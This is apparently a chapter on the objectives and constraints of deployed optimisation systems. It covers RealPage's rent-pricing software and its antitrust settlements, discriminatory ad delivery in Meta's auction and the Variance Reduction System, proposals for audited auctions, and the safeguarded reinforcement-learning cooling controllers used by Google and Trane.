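A pricing program that learns to keep prices high maximises profit, which is what its owner wants. In the notation introduced earlier, the score M matches the owner's value V, and the harm E falls on buyers. The hospital software, by contrast, optimised the wrong target, and Zillow lost its own money.

Under the demand formula in Calvano and colleagues' market, raising both prices from 1.47 to 1.78 reduces the share of potential buyers who purchase either product from 94% to 83%. Buyers lose about 1.37 in consumer surplus (the value of a purchase to the buyer beyond its price) for every 1 that the sellers gain.

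The usual checks for a faulty objective don't help here. A seller that compares forecast profit with actual profit will find that the program works, and one that tests it against the old pricing method may find that it works very well. *Protecting consumers from collusive prices due to AI* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) points out that programs could learn collusive rules without human intervention, oversight "or even knowledge", so even a conscientious manager might not know that anything was wrong. The fault lies in the combination of programs, which no single company controls unless competitors hand their pricing to a shared supplier, as many American landlords have done.

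## RealPage: rent-setting software used by competing landlords

RealPage, a Texas company, sells software that recommends rents to landlords. In 2023 its products covered about 4.2 million apartments, roughly a tenth of all rented homes in American metropolitan areas. Its main products fed private information from competing landlords into one system. The experiments with simulated sellers showed that pricing algorithms can reach high prices even without sharing data.

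The federal government and several states sued RealPage in August 2024, alleging that competing landlords' use of its rent-setting software broke competition law, and later added six large landlords to the case. The Justice Department's *United States of America et al. v. RealPage, Inc. et al* (2025) contains the complaint and the settlement. The complaint is the most detailed public account of the software, but the plaintiffs wrote it, and RealPage settled before any court ruled on its allegations.

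### How the software chose a rent

The lawsuit concerns three products, which used rivals' data differently.

| Product | Source of rivals' data | Use of rivals' data |
|---|---|---|
| AI Revenue Management (AIRM), from 2020 | Landlords' own lease records, updated nightly | Training the forecasting models, recommending rents, adjusting the price of each apartment |
| YieldStar, its predecessor | The same records | Recommending rents, adjusting the price of each apartment |
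| Lease Rent Options (LRO), bought in 2017 | Mostly figures that landlords typed in each week, from public websites or from asking rivals | Comparison when recommending rents |

The nightly records included information that public listings don't show, such as the rents tenants had agreed to, renewal offers and future vacancies. RealPage also sold accounting and management software, and its contracts let it use data from those products too. Altogether it had records on more than 16 million apartments, many of them in buildings that didn't use its pricing software.

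According to the complaint, AIRM and YieldStar priced each group of similar apartments in a building as follows:

1. The software picked nearby buildings with similar apartments and rents, and worked out the lowest and highest rents there after discounts.
2. It forecast how many leases the building would sign over time and checked whether actual leasing was keeping pace with the forecast.
3. If the building was ahead or behind, or if rivals' rents had moved, it recommended a change.
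4. It used an estimated demand curve, which shows how many tenants the building would gain or lose at each rent, to decide how big the change should be.
5. Once the building's manager had entered a rent, the software adjusted it for each apartment's features, how long the apartment had been empty and how many leases would end at the same time.

A manager could accept the recommendation, keep the previous day's rent or enter a different one. Accepting was easier, because managers could accept many recommendations at once but had to give a written reason for each one they declined. A RealPage adviser reviewed the reasons and could take a disagreement to the manager's boss. Landlords could also have recommendations accepted automatically, by default up to a 3% change in a day or 8% in a week. Some landlords used a setting that took account of when rivals' leases would end, so rivals' data affected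 their prices in the fifth step even if they had rejected every recommendation.

It is hard to tell how closely landlords followed the software. According to the complaint, they accepted 40% to 50% of its recommendations, counting only final rents within 1% of the recommended rent. More than 85% of final rents were within 5%, but on a $2,000 apartment that allows a difference of $100 either way. A landlord who ignored the software might often set a rent that close, because rents rarely change much in a day.

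### Features that discouraged lower rents

The Justice Department objected to four features in particular. The last column of the table shows what RealPage agreed to change.

| Feature | Effect alleged in the complaint | Change in the settlement |
|---|---|---|
| Hard floor | Recommendations could exceed the top of rivals' range but never fall below the bottom | Landlords can allow recommendations to fall as far below the range as they rise above it |
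| Revenue protection | If demand was too weak to meet the landlord's target, the software lowered the target instead of the rent | The software may not lower the target, except to round it |
| Sold-out mode | Once a building met its target, the software recommended the highest rent among its rivals | The software may use only the building's own information |
| Governor | The software recommended the best new rent if it would raise revenue, but the recent average if revenue was falling | Limits on increases and decreases must match, and the landlord sets them |

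An invented example shows how the first two features could work together. A landlord has ten empty apartments and wants to fill them all.

| Monthly rent | Apartments let | Total rent |
|---|---|---|
| $2,000 | 7 | $14,000 |
| $1,900 | 8 | $15,200 |
| $1,800 | 9 | $16,200 |
| $1,700 | 10 | $17,000 |

The landlord would earn the most at $1,700. But if the cheapest similar apartment nearby costs $1,900, the software can't recommend less than that. It cuts the target to eight leases and recommends $1,900, which leaves two apartments empty and costs the landlord $1,800 a month.

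The floor is a constraint that the optimiser must respect even when ignoring it would improve its objective. It works against the individual landlord but protects rivals from being undercut. If every nearby landlord followed the software, none would price below the current cheapest. The complaint also describes an upward feedback loop, in which one building's higher rent raises the range the software uses for its neighbours.

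RealPage also advised landlords to stop offering discounts such as a month of free rent. One of its presentations showed the share of apartments with such offers falling from about 30% in 2013 to under 15% in 2023. This decline alone doesn't prove tenants paid more, since a landlord can replace a discount with a lower monthly rent.

### The case for the software

RealPage says landlords make their own decisions and may follow, change or ignore its recommendations. It has also said that a building's own supply and demand matter much more than a competitor's rents. In a statement on the settlement, published in National Mortgage Professional's *RealPage Settles With Justice Department In Software Steering Suit*, it described its software as helping landlords make "informed, independent decisions".

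An empty apartment earns nothing, so landlords have good reason to cut a rent that is too high. *The Myth Of Computerized Price Fixing In Rental Housing*, a defence of the software by the landlord association AAMD, argues that the software finds the right rent with less trial and error and recommends cuts when apartments stay empty. But letting an apartment today means giving up the chance of a better tenant next month, as the researchers Froeb, Tschantz and Sokol point out in work presented by PYMNTS. A landlord with no interest in rivals' profits might therefore wait, so an empty apartment does not prove that landlords are coordinating.

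Another defence is that too few landlords use the software for it to control rents. RealClearMarkets' *Why Algorithmic Pricing Rather Benefits Consumers* (2024) puts the software's share at no more than 35% of rented apartment properties in any market. But local shares differ widely from city-wide figures, and a group of landlords can gain from raising prices together without covering the whole market, though it gains less because more tenants can move to buildings outside the group.

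### What happened to rents

The most thorough study of the software's effects is *Algorithmic Pricing in Multifamily Rentals* (Calder-Wang and Kim, 2026). It uses yearly rents and occupancy for apartment buildings in 50 metropolitan areas from 2005 to 2019, covering 37,216 buildings by the final year. No list of software users existed, so Calder-Wang and Kim built one from conference surveys, press releases and managers' social media pages.

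The study tried to separate two possible effects of the software. The software might help landlords respond faster to changes in demand, or it might set rents that maximise the combined profit of everyone using it. These effects should leave different patterns in the data.

| | Users compared with other landlords in a weak market | Users compared with other landlords in a strong market | As more neighbours use the same software |
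|---|---|---|---|
| Faster response | Lower rents, fuller buildings | Higher rents, emptier buildings | Users' rents and occupancy move in the same direction |
| Coordination | Higher rents, emptier buildings | Higher rents, emptier buildings | Users' rents rise and their occupancy falls |

During the recession of 2008 to 2010, landlords using the software charged lower rents and had fewer empty apartments than similar buildings nearby. This is good evidence that the software works as its defenders say. In the recovery, they charged more and had more empty apartments, which fits both explanations.

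The last column is more useful for detecting coordination. In neighbourhoods where more landlords used the same software, those landlords charged higher rents and had emptier buildings. Strong local demand would also have raised rents, but it would have filled the buildings. Higher running costs in those neighbourhoods could still produce the same pattern, so Calder-Wang and Kim added a third test.

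They estimated how tenants in ten cities respond to rents. If a typical building raised its rent by 1% on its own, it would lose about 3.3% of its tenants. If all the buildings in the data did so, they would lose only 1.3%, because tenants would have fewer cheaper places to go. Landlords who maximise joint profit therefore choose a larger markup, the gap between the rent and the cost of supplying an apartment.

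The researchers calculated the markup each theory implies and subtracted it from the actual rent to get an implied cost. Here are two invented buildings that cost the same to run.

| | Neighbours use the same software | Neighbours don't |
|---|---|---|
| Actual rent | $1,525 | $1,500 |
| Markup if each landlord maximises its own profit | $400 | $400 |
| Implied cost | $1,125 | $1,100 |
| Markup if users maximise joint profit | $425 | $400 |
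| Implied cost | $1,100 | $1,100 |

The theory that landlords maximise profits separately works only if the first building happens to cost $25 more to run. Across thousands of apartments, the better theory is the one whose implied costs are less related to things that should affect only markups, such as the number of similar buildings nearby.

For 2009 to 2017, the test favoured a model in which YieldStar users set rents to maximise their joint profit over one in which each maximised its own. The result was the same among LRO users, but the test found no significant evidence of coordination between the two groups. After RealPage bought LRO, the test could not clearly distinguish full coordination among all RealPage customers from competition, which is unsurprising if the two products continued to run separately.

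The LRO result does not fit well with the view that private data caused the problem. The evidence was almost as strong for LRO as for YieldStar (test statistics of 2.67 and 2.93, where 1.96 is the usual threshold), yet LRO relied mainly on figures that landlords entered themselves. Either landlords can end up coordinating without a pool of private records, or the test is detecting something else that users of the same software have in common.

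Calder-Wang and Kim estimate that coordination added $25 a month to the average user's markup in 2019. They put the national total at $1.5 billion a year, although their monthly figure of $105 million comes to about $1.26 billion. The $25 is the difference between two theoretical markups, so it doesn't measure the software's total effect on rent. In Seattle in 2009, they calculate that adjusting rents faster lowered users' rents by more than coordination raised them. By 2019, both effects were pushing rents up.

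The White House's estimate is much higher, at $70 a month for each apartment in buildings that used such algorithms, or more than $3.8 billion in 2023, according to NLIHC's *White House Council of Economic Advisors Releases Analysis of Costs*. But it doesn't independently confirm Calder-Wang and Kim's findings, because the Council took its figures for tenants' sensitivity to rent from an earlier version of their study, as its *Appendix for CEA Issue Brief* (2024) shows. The Council also calculated what coordination would cost, whereas Calder-Wang and Kim tested whether coordination fits the data.

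Calder-Wang and Kim never saw the algorithms, and their data end before AIRM existed. They list several ways coordinated prices could arise, some of them accidental. For example, the software might underestimate how many tenants a higher rent drives away, and so recommend rents that are too high for everyone. Pooled information can also change prices without collusion. A preliminary draft by Calder-Wang, Igami and colleagues (2026), *Information Sharing vs. Collusive Coordination*, aims to separate the effects of pooling information from those of collusion.

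### The settlements

The Justice Department filed its proposed settlement with RealPage on 24 November 2025. RealPage agreed to follow the terms while the court considered them, without admitting wrongdoing. The settlement sets separate terms for the daily running of the software and the training of its models.

The software may no longer use private data from other owners' buildings to recommend a rent, with two narrow exceptions. For a new building without enough history, it may use records from another metropolitan area, and RealPage may make limited use of surveys it collected before October 2024.

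RealPage may still train its models on rivals' private data if the data are at least 12 months old and don't come from a lease that is still running. Data from a one-year lease signed in January 2025 would qualify in January 2026. RealPage may train only one model on rivals' rents, the one that predicts whether tenants will renew. The three existing models may distinguish between states but not between smaller areas, and any new model trained on rivals' private data must be national.

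These limits are stricter than earlier federal guidance. Hogan Lovells' *Proposed DOJ settlement provides guidance on use of competitive information* notes that, until 2023, the agencies generally treated data more than three months old as unlikely to harm competition. But Lee Hepner of the American Economic Liberties Project, a campaign group, called the settlement a "total farce" in Common Dreams. He argued that landlords can fix prices with public data too.

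RealPage must also let landlords reject recommendations without obstruction and may not reward them for accepting. A monitor can inspect RealPage's code for at least three years. In a separate proposed judgment filed in August 2025, Greystar, the country's largest apartment manager, agreed not to use pricing software that relies on rivals' sensitive data (Justice Department, 2025).

Renters began filing their own lawsuits in 2022. In October 2026, a federal court in Tennessee gave final approval to settlements with dozens of landlords (Strupp, 2026, *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*). The settlement fund is $359,925,000, according to the official settlement website (Angeion Group, *In re RealPage, Inc., Rental Software Antitrust Litigation (No. II)*). The landlords denied wrongdoing, and the court did not decide who was right. RealPage is not on the website's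 list of settling defendants.

The fund comes to about $86 for each of the 4.2 million apartments, before legal fees. That is less than four months of the $25 markup, though the fund covers tenancies over seven years.

### State laws in California and New York

McQuade (2025) argues that existing competition law doesn't deal adequately with arrangements like RealPage's. Gardner and Londoño (2026), in *Are Algorithms Enabling Automated Collusion?*, disagree. They point to a case won by Las Vegas hotels that used the same pricing software but didn't pool private data. In their view, that result and the RealPage settlement show that courts and enforcers can already tell harmful sharing from ordinary competition. They acknowledge, however, that a settlement binds only those who sign it.

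California's Assembly Bill 325 took effect in January 2026 and covers every industry. It defines a "common pricing algorithm" as a method that two or more people use and that draws on competitors' data to influence prices or other terms. The law forbids using or distributing one as part of an agreement to restrain trade, or coercing someone to adopt its recommended price, but using one is not illegal in itself. The law also makes it easier to sue, because plaintiffs no longer have to allege facts that tend to rule out independent decisions.

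New York's law took effect in December 2025 and applies only to rented homes. It targets software that collects rents, supply levels or lease dates from two or more landlords, analyses them, and recommends rents or other terms. Companies may not use such software to help landlords avoid competing. A landlord who knowingly or recklessly follows its recommendations can be liable even without having spoken to a rival.

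New York's definition includes historical data and the training of algorithms. A product trained on rivals' year-old leases might therefore comply with the federal settlement but still break New York law. The settlement expressly leaves states free to set stricter rules.

### Data, algorithm or agreement

The federal limits on private records make it harder for a landlord's software to respond to what a rival is charging this week, but competing landlords can still use the same model and feed it public rents. If the LRO result reflects real coordination, removing private data may not be enough to end it.

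The changes to the floor, the lease target and the governor stop the algorithm from favouring rent increases, whatever data it uses. But they were written for features that investigators had already found. Even without those features, a model that underestimates tenants' sensitivity to rent could still recommend rents that are too high. To detect this, the monitor would have to compare the model's predictions with what tenants did.

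California's law mainly targets agreements between firms. Landlords can still use software that fills empty apartments in a recession, but someone must show that there was an agreement or coercion. New York avoids part of that difficulty by treating the use of certain software as participation in an agreement, but its law may also forbid useful forecasts. Neither law clearly covers two landlords whose separate programs learn from public listings to keep rents high.

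## Meta's advertising system and the court-supervised limit on skewed delivery

The RealPage settlement restricts the data and rules that a pricing program may use. In 2022 the Justice Department had instead limited the results of the advertising system run by Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram. For most housing adverts, the gender and estimated racial mix of the people who see an advert must stay close to that of the people who could have seen it.

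Advertisers set the audience for an advert, and Meta's software selects which people in that audience see it. An employer can therefore target both men and women and still reach mostly men.

### How the auction chooses an advert

Each time someone scrolls to a space for an advert, Meta's software holds an auction among the adverts aimed at that person. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, give the formula that decides the winner:

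total value = bid × estimated action rate + quality score

The estimated action rate is the predicted chance that the person will do what the advertiser wants, such as click on the advert. The quality score rates the advert's text and images. The advert with the highest total value wins. Meta's automated bidders usually set the bids, so advertisers don't see them.

Suppose a lumber company and a supermarket both advertise jobs to the same men and women. Each bids $1 per click, and each advert has a quality score of 1 cent.

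| Advert | Predicted clicks, men | Total value, men | Predicted clicks, women | Total value, women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lumber job | 3% | 4 cents | 1% | 2 cents |
| Supermarket job | 2% | 3 cents | 2% | 3 cents |

The lumber advert wins every auction for a man and loses every auction for a woman, even though a quarter of the clicks would come from women if Meta showed it to everyone. Real predictions differ from person to person, so the split is rarely this complete.

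Delivery can also be uneven when the predicted response is the same for everyone. Suppose a landlord bids $1 per click for an advert with a predicted click rate of 2% and a quality score of 1 cent, giving it a total value of 3 cents ($1 × 2% + 1 cent). Other advertisers pay more to reach women, so the best competing advert is worth 2 cents for a man and 4 cents for a woman. The landlord's advert is therefore shown only to men. If the landlord bid $2, the advert's total value would rise to 5 cents and it would be shown to both.

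None of these advertisers wanted to exclude anyone, and they may all be happy with the clicks they get. The people harmed never hear about a job or a home, and they can't complain about an advert they haven't seen.

### Experiments with identical targeting

Ali, Korolova and colleagues (2019), in *Discrimination through optimization*, spent more than $8,500 on Facebook adverts to test whether this happens in practice. They first ran the same advert with daily budgets from $1 to $50. Men made up more than 55% of the people it reached on the smallest budgets, but less than 45% on the largest. One would expect this if women cost more to reach, as in the landlord example.

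The researchers then kept the budget and target audience the same and changed the content. The audience for a bodybuilding advert was over 75% men, while the audience for a cosmetics advert was over 90% women. Most of the gap came from the pictures. When the adverts contained only a web link, with no picture, headline or text, the audience was 48% men for bodybuilding and 40% men for cosmetics, and adding words made little difference. When the researchers swapped the pictures on two running adverts, the gender mix reversed within an hour, although men's and women's click rates had barely changed.

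To find out whether users or software caused the skew, the researchers made pictures 98% transparent. People saw a white square, but a computer could still read the image. Among all American users, the invisible pictures chosen to appeal to men reached an audience that was close to 60% men, and those chosen to appeal to women reached one that was about 45% men. The visible versions gave similar results. Users can't have been reacting to pictures they couldn't see, so Facebook's software was almost certainly classifying the images itself. Feedback from early clicks on the same advert can't explain the skew either, though clicks on older adverts may have shaped the software's predictions.

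The most important experiments used adverts for real opportunities. Facebook did not report the race of the people an advert reached, so the researchers used North Carolina voter records, which include race. They built a target audience of White voters from some parts of the state and Black voters from others, then used Facebook's figures for each area to estimate the racial make-up of the people reached. Adverts for eleven kinds of job ran at the same time, with the same budget and target audience. In the most extreme cases, adverts for lumber jobs reached an audience that was 90% male and 72% White, adverts for supermarket cashier jobs reached one that was 85% female, and adverts for taxi jobs reached one that was 75% Black. All the adverts faced the same competition from other advertisers, so differences in price alone can't explain these gaps.

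Housing adverts showed little skew by gender but a clear skew by race. The audience for luxury rental adverts was about 73% Black, compared with 51% for adverts for cheap houses for sale, so the skew evidently does not always follow an obvious stereotype.

The researchers ran their own adverts and set them to attract clicks, so the results can't show how unevenly the typical job or housing advert was delivered. Ali and colleagues also distinguish skew from discrimination. Few people would object if cosmetics adverts mostly reached women, but American law prohibits discrimination in adverts for jobs, housing and credit.

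In 2019, to settle several lawsuits, Facebook stopped letting advertisers use age, gender or postcode to target adverts for housing, jobs and credit. Ali and colleagues warned that this would not fix skewed delivery and might make the delivery software's choices matter more, because a broader audience gives it more people to choose from. Later audits supported the warning. Imana and colleagues describe how job and education adverts were still skewed, and how bias persisted in a tool that Facebook had redesigned to find audiences without using protected characteristics.

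### The 2022 settlement

The Justice Department sued Meta on 21 June 2022 and announced a settlement the same day. Its complaint alleged that Meta's housing adverts discriminated by race, colour, religion, sex, disability, family status and national origin. It also alleged that the delivery software used some of these characteristics to predict which adverts were relevant to each user. Reuters (2022) reported that Meta denied wrongdoing. A court approved the settlement on 27 June without a trial on the allegations.

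Meta paid a penalty of $115,054, the legal maximum, according to the Justice Department's page on the case. It stopped offering housing advertisers its "Special Ad Audience" tool, which found users who resembled an existing group. It also agreed to build what became the Variance Reduction System, which adjusts bids to bring an advert's audience closer to the target mix. The system began running on American housing adverts in early 2023, according to Meta's *An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts* (2023). Meta later extended it voluntarily to job and credit adverts.

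### Measuring the gap

"Variance" here has a special meaning, different from the one in statistics. It is the smallest share of an advert's impressions (the times Meta shows it) that would have to move between groups to match the target mix:

variance = ½ × the sum over groups of |eligible share − delivered share|

A group's delivered share is its share of the advert's impressions. Its eligible share is its share of all the adverts, from any advertiser, that people in the target audience saw in the previous 30 days. Here is an invented example for race:

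| Group | Eligible share | Delivered share | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 15% | 9% | 6 points |
| Hispanic | 20% | 16% | 4 points |
| White | 55% | 67% | 12 points |
| Other | 10% | 8% | 2 points |

The differences add up to 24 points, and the variance is half of that, 12%. Moving 12% of the impressions from White users to the other groups would remove the variance.

This target is narrower than equal treatment of the whole population. It takes as given whatever audience the advertiser has lawfully chosen, and it gives more weight to heavy users of Facebook and Instagram because they see more adverts.

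Meta knows the gender that users report, but it has to estimate race from surnames and postcodes. It adds random noise to the counts so that nobody can work out an individual's race from them.

### How the controller adjusts bids

Timmaraju, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Fairness in Personalized Ads Using Impression Variance Aware Reinforcement Learning*, describe how the system they built at Meta changes the result of an auction:

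1. After each batch of impressions, the system estimates which groups have seen the advert too rarely or too often.
2. When the advert next competes for a user, two controllers, one for gender and one for race, receive these estimates and a numerical summary of the user's activity. They do not receive the user's own gender or race.
3. Each controller votes on whether to raise the bid. If both vote to raise it, the system multiplies the bid by a fixed amount. Otherwise it leaves the bid alone or, in a stronger version, lowers it.
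4. The auction then runs as usual with the new bid.

Training rewarded the controllers for impressions that went to under-served groups and penalised them for impressions that went to over-served ones. Since the controllers have no access to users' gender or race, they have to learn which patterns of activity are more common in each group. Their choices don't affect which user appears next, so they choose the action with the higher predicted reward, as a bandit algorithm does.

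In the landlord example, multiplying the bid by 1.6 for a woman raises the advert's total value from 3 cents to 4.2, which beats the rival's 4. Multiplying it by 0.4 for a man lowers the total value to 1.8 cents, so the advert loses to the rival's 2. Both changes make the audience more balanced, but the second does so by showing the advert to fewer people.

In a two-week test on live adverts, the system was much more effective when it could lower bids as well as raise them. Raising bids alone cut the share of housing adverts with a variance above 10% by 54% for gender and 30% for race. When the system could also lower bids, the cuts were 76% and 54%.

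### Targets and results

The settlement requires only a minimum share of housing adverts to have a variance of 10% or less, and a separate minimum share to have a variance of 5% or less. The table gives the final targets for adverts with more than 1,000 impressions, and the results for May to August 2024 from Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024).

| Variance | Adverts that must comply | Adverts that did |
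|---|---|---|
| Gender, 10% or less | 91.7% | 95.1% |
| Gender, 5% or less | 84.5% | 89.0% |
| Estimated race, 10% or less | 81.0% | 85.5% |
| Estimated race, 5% or less | 61.0% | 68.8% |

Meta also met the slightly lower targets for adverts with at least 300 impressions. Adverts with fewer than 300 don't count.

Guidehouse, a consulting firm, is the settlement's independent reviewer. Meta proposed the firm and pays it, and the Justice Department had to agree to the choice. Guidehouse's results matched Meta's exactly, but it calculated them from totals that Meta supplied for each advert. It also tested Meta's method on artificial data. These checks would reveal a mistake in the calculation but are much less likely to reveal that Meta had miscounted who saw an advert. Guidehouse did not place test adverts of its own.

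The Justice Department says court supervision was due to last until 27 June 2026. Its case page lists five Guidehouse reports, the last revised in December 2024. Its *Updates On Meta Platforms, Inc.'s Compliance With Settlement Agreement* (2025) dates from January 2025. Neither page covers the final year and a half of supervision, and it is unclear whether Meta kept the system running after the term was due to end.

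### Fewer people at a higher cost

Imana and colleagues did the first independent test of the system on live adverts. They placed each advert twice, once without a housing label and once with one to switch the system on. The adverts were for things other than housing, including golf, a hair product and university courses, because Meta may reject unlabelled housing adverts. Each version had a $20 budget and ran for a day.

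In all 18 pairs that measured race, the variance was above 10% without the system and below 10% with it. The variance for gender had less room for improvement because it was already below 5% without the system in 15 of 18 pairs.

The researchers did not have the true eligible shares, so they estimated them from the average delivery of the adverts labelled as housing. This may make those adverts look closer to the target than they were. The result is still convincing evidence that the system changes delivery, because adverts for things as different as golf and a hair product reached audiences with similar racial mixes.

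But across all 36 pairs, switching the system on reduced the average number of people reached by 9.8% and raised the cost of reaching each person by 12%. The hair product advert had originally reached mostly Black users and women. In four of six comparisons, the system reduced the number of people the advert reached in both of the groups compared.

This loss appears to be avoidable. The researchers split a $20 budget equally among four campaigns, for Black men, Black women, White men and White women. In the large majority of tests, the split budget reached more people in every group than the Variance Reduction System did. Equal budgets don't guarantee equal delivery. Most advertisers don't know their audience's race, but Meta already estimates it and could use those estimates.

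The voluntary extension to jobs and credit seems weaker. When the researchers labelled the hair product advert as housing, 43% to 44% of its impressions went to Black users. The share was 55% to 60% when they labelled it as a job or credit advert, and 60% to 65% when they gave it no label. This test used one advert on three audiences, so it can't give the average effect. It does show that a voluntary promise to use the same system need not produce the same results. Meta has no legal duty to meet the housing targets for job and credit adverts.

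### What the limit leaves out

The compliance measure is a proxy for access to housing, and it counts impressions instead of people. An advert shown once to each of 100 men and 100 times to one woman would have zero variance for gender. The measure also excludes the cost to advertisers and the total number of people reached. Upturn (2025), a research and advocacy group, points out that the terms do not prevent the total number of impressions from falling.

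The targets also count every advert above the minimum size equally, whether it has a thousand impressions or a million. Meta could meet the 10% target for race while leaving out 19% of adverts. Imana and colleagues looked at almost 33,000 political adverts, assuming that housing adverts vary in size in a similar way, and found that the largest 19% had 79% of all impressions. There is no evidence that Meta exempts its largest advertisers, but if it did, this would not be visible in the published totals. Separate targets for large and small adverts would fix this.

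The complaint alleged discrimination on seven grounds, but the system measures only gender and estimated race. A housing advert could reach very few disabled people or families with children and still comply.

An advert can reach a balanced audience and still be harmful. A scam advert that reached men and women equally, for example, would have a variance of zero. The auction can also favour scams, because a fraudster who makes $5 from each click can afford to outbid an honest seller who makes $2. The quality score counts against the scam only if Meta's software recognises it as a scam.

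### Charging advertisers for harm

Parker, Maayan and colleagues (2026), in *Audited Auctions*, propose making advertisers pay for the harm their adverts do to other people. After an auction, the platform or an outside body would audit some adverts and fine the advertisers whose adverts caused harm. Advertisers would take the expected fines into account when deciding whether and how much to bid.

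Parker and colleagues' mathematical model gives each advertiser a value v, which is what winning is worth to that advertiser, and an effect e on everyone else, which is negative if the advert does harm. An ordinary auction picks the advertiser with the highest v, but the best choice for society is the one with the highest v + e. They illustrate the difference with two advertisers.

| Advertiser | Value to advertiser (v) | Effect on others (e) | Total |
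|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful | 1 | +1 | 2 |
| Harmful | 2 | −3 | −1 |

The harmful advertiser wins an ordinary auction. The result changes if the winner must pay a fine equal to any harm its advert causes and receives a payment equal to any benefit. If the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid, each advertiser then does best by bidding v + e. The helpful advertiser bids 2, the harmful one stays out, and the advert with the greatest total benefit wins.

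Parker and colleagues also study fines on everyone who enters the auction, including those who lose. These fines can keep harmful advertisers out, but they don't change the bids of advertisers who stay in, so the best advert may still lose.

The main difficulty is telling harmful adverts from helpful ones. Suppose auditors check one winning advert in ten, and fine the advertiser in 50% of checks on harmful adverts and 40% of checks on helpful ones. The expected fine per winning advert is then 5% of the full fine if the advert is harmful and 4% if it is helpful.

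| Full fine | Expected fine, helpful | Expected fine, harmful | Who still bids |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.8 | 1.0 | Both |
| 30 | 1.2 | 1.5 | Only the harmful advertiser |
| 50 | 2.0 | 2.5 | Neither |

No level of fine removes only the harmful advertiser, because the helpful one gains less from winning and so drops out at a lower fine. A fine of 30 drives out only the helpful advertiser, so the harmful one still wins, as it would with no fines. If auditors wrongly fined helpful advertisers in only 10% of audits, a fine of 50 would drive out the harmful advertiser but not the helpful one, which would expect to pay 0.5.

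Parker and colleagues estimate that audits could bring benefits of roughly $1 million to $10 million a month for political adverts on one large platform. They based this on about 11,800 posts on X, using likes, replies and similar actions as a proxy for value to the advertiser, and users' notes about misleading posts as a proxy for harm. Ordinary posts may differ greatly from paid adverts, and they call the figure illustrative.

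The model also assumes an auctioneer that aims to maximise total benefit. A platform that earns money from winning bids has less reason to drive away a high bidder, so a regulator might have to require the audits and check their accuracy.

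## Google's data-centre cooling: an optimiser run inside fixed limits

Google's engineers set limits on the software before they let it control the cooling in the company's data centres, and they kept the old controls ready in case it failed. The limits on RealPage's rent software and Meta's advertising system, by contrast, came out of lawsuits.

Servers turn nearly all the electricity they use into heat, which fans, pumps, chillers and cooling towers have to remove. Cooling takes 30% to 40% of the energy used in a typical large data centre, according to *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Zhan, Zhu and colleagues, 2025). Switching the cooling off would save the most cooling energy, so an optimiser used for this job must have limits.

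### From advice to direct control

In 2016 Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind built a system that recommended cooling settings, which staff checked and applied by hand. Google reported that the system cut the energy used for cooling by up to 40%. According to Uptime Institute's *AI cooling optimization* (2026), this is still the industry's best-known benchmark. Staff learned useful practices from the system, such as spreading the load over more machines, but applying the recommendations took too much work. They asked whether Google could get similar savings without the manual steps.

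By August 2018 the software was adjusting the cooling itself in several data centres (Gamble and Gao, 2018, *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control*). Every five minutes, a program in the cloud reads thousands of sensors, predicts how different settings would affect energy use and temperature, and sends the best permitted settings to the data centre. The system has eight safeguards.

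| Safeguard | What happens |
|---|---|
| Uncertainty estimates | The program discards actions if it has little confidence in their effects |
| Two-stage check | The program checks each action against the operators' limits, then the data centre's local control system checks it again against its own |
| Monitoring | The system watches continuously for broken limits |
| Constant communication | The cloud program and the plant stay in contact |
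| Automatic failover | If the program breaks a limit, the plant moves to a neutral state |
| Smooth transfer | The hand-over avoids sudden changes to the equipment |
| Ordinary controls | The plant's existing rules take over when the program stops |
| Human override | Staff can take control at any time |

The local check would still block a forbidden setting if the cloud program were faulty. Knight Capital also had a limit on its account, but it could not block an order. Gamble and Gao did not report how often each safeguard was triggered, so it is hard to tell which ones the system needed.

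Google also kept the program within a narrower range of settings than the equipment allowed, and accepted smaller savings as a result. Even so, the reported saving rose from 12% at launch to about 30% nine months later. The 30% is measured against the data centres' own past performance, so other changes over the period may account for some of it.

### How the controller picks an action

*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) gives the fullest technical account, but it covers a later project. Working with Trane, which supplies building controls, Luo and colleagues adapted Google's approach to a plant that cools several university buildings and to a commercial building with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic. Rawat counts this project as reinforcement learning but does not count Google's data-centre system, because no public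 primary source confirms what kind of controller Google used. Luo and colleagues describe the two systems' core algorithms only as similar.

The objective was to minimise the plant's energy use. Each action consisted of 12 settings, such as the temperature of the chilled water and the number of pumps running. The engineers wrote 59 constraints on these settings, which the software was guaranteed to meet. They wrote another 24 on sensor readings, such as a maximum water temperature, which the software could meet only as reliably as it could predict the readings.

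Every five minutes, the controller went through these steps:

1. It generated up to about 100,000 combinations of settings that met the 59 constraints.
2. Ten neural networks predicted the energy use and the constrained sensor readings that would follow each combination, usually over the next 15 minutes. The networks had the same design but different starting values, so they tended to disagree where they had little data. The controller used the spread of their predictions as its measure of uncertainty.
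3. It discarded a combination if the average prediction for any constrained reading, plus the spread, went over the limit.
4. From the rest, it chose the combination with the lowest predicted energy use plus spread.
5. The building's own control system checked the choice and could change it.

The controller minimised μ_E(a) + σ_E(a) over actions a for which μ_c(a) + σ_c(a) ≤ u. Here μ is an average prediction, σ is its spread, E is energy, c is a constrained reading and u is its upper limit. For example, if the water temperature had a limit of 45°F (7.2°C), the controller could choose only actions for which the average predicted temperature plus its spread was at most 45°F.

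| Action | Predicted power (kW) | Predicted water temperature | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 400 ± 10 | 44.5 ± 1.0°F | Discarded, since 45.5 is over the limit |
| B | 420 ± 40 | 44.0 ± 0.5°F | Allowed, with a score of 460 |
| C | 440 ± 10 | 43.0 ± 0.5°F | Allowed, and chosen with a score of 450 |

An optimiser that used only the averages would choose A. The margin for uncertainty rules A out and makes C preferable to B. But the margin offers no protection against a fault in the data that all ten networks share, because their predictions would agree and still be wrong.

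### Savings in two buildings

At each site, the new controller and the existing one ran the plant on alternate days for three months. The researchers left out the two hours after each switch and compared only hours with similar outdoor temperatures and cooling demand. The new controller used 9% less energy at the university and 13% less in the commercial building. Trane had tuned the existing controller beforehand, so the savings in an average building might be larger.

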